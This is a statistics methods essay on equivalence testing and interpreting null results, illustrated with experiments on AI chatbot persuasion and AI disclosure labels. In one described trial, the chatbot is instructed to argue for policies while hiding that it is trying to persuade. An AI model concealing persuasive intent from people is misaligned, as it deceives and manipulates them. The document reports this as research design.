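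Team A's data are compatible with an appeal that shifts opinion 5 points in the intended direction, which most campaigns would welcome, and with one that shifts it 5 points the other way. They rule out only very large effects, such as the 8.4-point shift that conversations with GPT-4o produced in British opinion. Team B's data rule out any gain above 1.5 points. Assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, these results imply that team A had about 115 people per arm and team B about 4,800.

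Team A's p-value is 0.88 and team B's is 0.33, so a reader who took a high p-value as evidence of no effect would trust the wrong study. This mistake is common. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was close to zero.

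### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that the effect is at least as large as some margin, then try to reject that assumption. If they succeed, they can treat the effect as too small to matter.

Each team chooses its margin before it collects any data. Suppose both choose 2 points in either direction. Each then runs two one-sided tests, which check whether the effect is above −2 and whether it is below 2. To pass both at the 5% level, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. Team B passes both tests because its estimate is 4.9 standard errors above −2 and 2.9 below 2. Team A's estimate is only 0.75 standard errors above −2 and 0.45 below 2, so it fails both.

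The team can read the same result from a 90% confidence interval, because both tests succeed exactly when the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on one side. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, explains that the team need not correct for running two tests, since it must pass both to claim equivalence.

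*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) adds a test for effects that are large enough to matter. A team can claim such an effect only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin. The table applies the paper's rules to both teams' results and to three more invented ones, with a margin of 2 points.

| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
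|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (team A) | −5.0 to 6.0 | −6.0 to 7.0 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 (team B) | −0.3 to 1.3 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Too small to matter |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Above zero, but too small to matter |
| 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Above zero, but may or may not matter |
| 6.0 | 3.5 to 8.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | Large enough to matter |

The estimate of 3.0 points is statistically significant and fails the equivalence test, but the true effect could still be 1.5 points.

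Passing an equivalence test does not show that the effect is zero, so the textbook chapter advises against writing that there was "no effect" or that two groups were "similar". A team should state the margin wherever it states the conclusion. It should also plan for a small true effect, which would make equivalence harder to show. In the chapter's example, with a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, the required sample rises from 88 to 109 people per group if the true effect is 0.1 instead of zero.

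### Choosing a margin when the audience is large

A conventional benchmark, such as 0.2 standard deviations for a "small" effect, is a poor choice of margin, and Isager and Fitzgerald advise against it. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points, more than half of GPT-4o's effect in the British studies.

A better margin is based on the practical consequences of an effect. A campaign can use the effect at which a message pays for itself. A regulator worried about elections could start from the number of switched votes that would change a result. If a candidate leads by 40,000 votes, that number is slightly more than 20,000. A chatbot would then have to switch just over 0.5% of the voters who talk to it if 4 million do, and just over 20% if 100,000 do.

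Ruling out an effect of 0.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question takes about 170,000 people per arm, which no panel can supply. A survey can use a larger margin, because the 0.5 points refers to votes on election day and survey effects shrink before then. If 14% of the effect survives, which was the median guess of the experts Chen and colleagues asked about campaign ads, the survey margin becomes 3.6 points and about 3,400 people per arm are enough. If 1% survives, which was the lowest guess, the margin becomes 50 points, and practically any message would be judged to have no meaningful effect. The choice of margin therefore depends on how much of the effect survives, which nobody knows well.

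A team running a replication can base the margin on the size of the original study. In the "small telescopes" approach, which the textbook chapter attributes to Uri Simonsohn, the margin is the effect the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For a trial with 150 people per arm, that is about 0.18 standard deviations. If the replication rules out an effect this large, the original trial was too small to reliably detect any remaining effect. That is a sound criticism of the original trial, but an effect of 0.1 standard deviations could still matter to a campaign with a million readers.

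Because fixed margins are hard to justify, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers should report the smallest margin their data support. For the test described above, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 6.0 points for team A and 1.3 for team B. Readers can then compare this margin with whatever effect matters to them.

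The objection to choosing a margin this way is that a team would claim equivalence every time, as *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) shows. Koobs and Koning reply that the margin is still a valid upper limit on the effect, and more useful to people making decisions than a pass or fail result at a margin they may not agree with. Both points can hold if the team reports the margin without claiming equivalence. Team A, for example, can say that its data rule out effects above 6 points, but not that its appeal is equivalent to no appeal.

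Bayesian researchers also need a margin, which they call a region of practical equivalence. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each effect size was before the study, and update it with the data. With a flat prior, under which every effect size is equally plausible, the probability that the effect is smaller than 2 points is 45% for team A and 99.8% for team B. A sceptical prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, raises team A's figure to 76%. Most of that comes from the prior, which already put the probability at 68%, so a team should show how its conclusion changes under other reasonable priors.

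### An equivalence test of AI labels

On 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had just tested such a notice in a trial with 1,500 British adults. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, talked for two to six turns with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for it, and then rated the policy again.

One group saw a plain chat window. The second first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then banners throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The model had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adapt its messages to the group.

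Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the instructions. After adjustment for people's first ratings, the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The table compares the label with no disclosure.

| Outcome | Margin set in advance | Estimate | 90% interval | Smallest margin the data support |
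|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (0–100) | ±3.7 | +0.06 | −1.97 to 2.08 | ±2.1 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | ±5.2 | +1.35 | −0.96 to 3.65 | ±3.65 |
| Feeling manipulated (1–7) | ±0.4 | +0.05 | −0.13 to 0.22 | ±0.22 |

The label passed all three tests, but the margin for persuasion was wide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set it at 3.7 points, based on an effect of 0.15 standard deviations in pilot data. That is 29% of the rise in the group without a disclosure, so a label that removed a quarter of the persuasion would have counted as making no practical difference. The data rule out a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16%, which is a stronger result than the test required.

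The result applies to people who already know they are talking to an AI. At the end of the study, 98% of those who saw no label said that their partner was an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. The label could hardly change this belief, so the study cannot show whether the belief affects persuasion. The immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence on that question, because their chatbot was equally persuasive when it posed as a teacher.

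The equivalence does not extend to AI-written posts in a news feed either, where people may have no idea who wrote them. Everyone in the study had to complete two turns, so it could not detect whether a label made people ignore a campaign's chatbot altogether. The study also used only one model and one persuasive prompt.

The finding about the instructions is also limited, because the card revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and the order it had been given to hide that aim, and any of these could have caused the reduction.

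In the same paper, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the mistake that equivalence tests prevent. They write that anger "did not rise" when people saw the instructions, but they base this on a nonsignificant difference from the label group (0.13 on a seven-point scale, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.27). They ran no equivalence test for anger. Compared with the group that saw no disclosure, anger was 0.15 points higher, which is significant without a correction for multiple tests. It would be more accurate to write that any rise in anger was small.

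### Kane's seven explanations

A precise null result can still be misleading if something in the study kept an effective message from working. Kane lists seven ways this can happen in a survey experiment.

| Explanation | How to check it in a study of AI messages | When to plan the check |
|---|---|---|
| People did not pay attention | Test attention before assignment and compare the effect at different levels of attention | Beforehand |
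| The message did not change the belief or feeling it targeted | Ask about that belief or feeling after the message | Beforehand, since the survey needs the question |
| People had already met the arguments | Ask before assignment how closely they have followed the topic | Beforehand |
| The sample was too small | Calculate the sample for the smallest effect that matters | Beforehand, though the interval shows the precision achieved |
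| The outcome measure was too noisy | Ask several questions and see whether the answers relate to party or ideology as expected | Beforehand |
| Opinions had no room to move | Look at the average in the control group | Afterwards, but only a better scale can prevent the problem |
| Opposite effects cancelled out | Compare how widely opinions vary in each arm, then look at subgroups | Afterwards for the variation, beforehand for the subgroups |

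Kane recommends registering these checks in advance so that researchers do not use them to search for a significant result. More than one explanation can apply to the same study.

Most of the explanations on the list are unlikely to account for the label result. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. Answers to the three opinion questions agreed closely, and support averaged about 50 out of 100 before the conversation, so it could move either way. The third explanation is harder to rule out, because people had worked out for themselves that they were talking to an AI.

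Opposite effects on different issues, which would cancel out in the average, are harder to rule out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr split the 60 issues by how persuadable people were on them. The label's estimated effect was +1.1 points on the less persuadable half and −0.8 on the more persuadable half. Both estimates are close to zero, but the p-values imply 90% intervals that reach about 3.8 points from zero on one side, so neither half would have passed the equivalence test on its own.

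Comparing the standard deviation in each arm is a weak check for some kinds of opposing effects that cancel out. Suppose an appeal moves a random half of people up by 6 points and the other half down by 6. The standard deviation rises only from 25 to 25.7, a change that a trial with 1,000 people per arm would usually miss. The check works better when a message polarises people. If supporters start at 70 and move up by 6 while opponents start at 30 and move down by 6, the standard deviation rises from 25 to 30.

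EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, written for field experiments, adds explanations that also apply to AI messages. One is that the control group may already be getting something similar to the treatment, like the slanted cards in the Google DeepMind evaluation. Another is that, when the outcome is an amount of money, a few very large values can hide a difference in averages. A test based on ranks, which uses only who gave more than whom, may detect an effect that a comparison of averages misses. A team expecting a few large donations should choose its test before seeing the donations.

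### Including an effect that should appear

Each of Kane's checks tests for a particular fault, whereas a positive control tests the whole study at once by including an effect that earlier research has established. *Beyond the null*, an article on true negative findings, recommends positive controls to ensure that a study tests what it is supposed to test.

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives an example from drug research. To find compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film, researchers put each candidate in a well on a plate. Other wells contain an antibiotic known to stop the film completely. If the film grows there too, something is wrong with the plate, and a candidate's failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't work. Hunter and colleagues call the antibiotic wells a "non-null" control,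 because researchers assume from prior knowledge that their outcome differs from zero.

A null result is easier to interpret if the trial includes an extra arm with a message that has worked before on similar people. Suppose a new appeal moves opinion by 0.5 points, while a chatbot conversation moves it by 8 points, as it did in earlier trials. The appeal itself is probably weak, because the participants were open to persuasion and the questions could register a change. If the conversation fails too, the team has learned little about the appeal. The panel may be full of bots, the software may have failed, or the earlier finding may have been exaggerated.

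A positive control is most informative when its effect is close to the smallest one that matters, because a trial that can detect an 8-point effect may still miss a 1-point effect. In the disclosure study, the group that saw the instructions was the positive control for the label. It showed that a card before the chat could reduce persuasion by 7 points. The evidence against a 3-point reduction from the label comes from the narrow interval around its estimated effect. In Kalla's field experiment, the open conversation showed that participants' attitudes could move, but not that the trial could detect the tiny effect of covert arguments.

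Hunter and colleagues also define "null" controls, which should produce no change. In a brain-stimulation study they describe, response accuracy still changed in some people who received no stimulation, so the researchers had reason to be cautious about similar changes in the treated groups. In a persuasion trial, a neutral conversation can serve as a null control. The disclosure study did not have one, so some of the 12.6-point rise without a disclosure could have come from answering the same questions twice. That would not bias the comparisons between groups, but it makes it less certain that the instructions cut the effect roughly in half.

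### Looking only at people who saw the message

After a null result, a team may suspect that the message worked on those who read it. The team can check this without selection bias if it measured attention before assignment. The check is most informative if the team preregistered it and tests whether the effect differs between attentive and inattentive people. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other does not establish a difference. If the attentive group shows no effect, that estimate needs its own confidence interval, which will be wider than the full sample's because the group is smaller.

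The CACE is also a legitimate option, but the estimate for people exposed to the message can be imprecise even when the estimate for everyone assigned to it is precise. If half of team B's participants read the appeal, the estimated effect on readers is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 2.7. Team B can still conclude that sending the appeal changes average opinion by less than 2 points, but it can't rule out a larger effect from reading it because the interval for readers extends beyond 2.

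Rauchfleisch and Jungherr calculated a CACE for people who remembered the chatbot's instructions. At the end of the survey, 79.1% of those who had seen the instructions recalled them, and 1.4% of the label group wrongly did so. Dividing the effect of −6.66 points from this analysis by the difference in recall gives −8.57. They report both figures and label the analysis exploratory because they had not registered it. The −8.57 figure overestimates the effect if some people read the instructions, became more sceptical and then forgot them.

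Any team that analyzes results by exposure should give the intention-to-treat estimate first, say how and when it measured exposure, and report every definition of exposure it tried.

Dropping people who fail a check after the message can hide a real effect. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, of whom 600 are interested in the topic and 400 are not. Without the appeal, 20% of the interested and 5% of the uninterested sign, and the appeal raises both rates by 3 percentage points. All the interested people pass a check at the end. None of the uninterested pass without the appeal, but its striking opening helps 150 of them pass. Among those who pass, 120 of 600 sign without the appeal and 150 of 750 sign with it. Both rates are 20%, so the appeal appears to have no effect.

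| Participants analysed | Appeal arm | Control arm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 3 points |
| Those who passed the check | 150 of 750 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0 points |

Among those who passed, the appeal seems to have no effect, because the extra uninterested people lower the signing rate by exactly as much as the appeal raises it. With a large enough sample, this analysis would pass an equivalence test at any margin.
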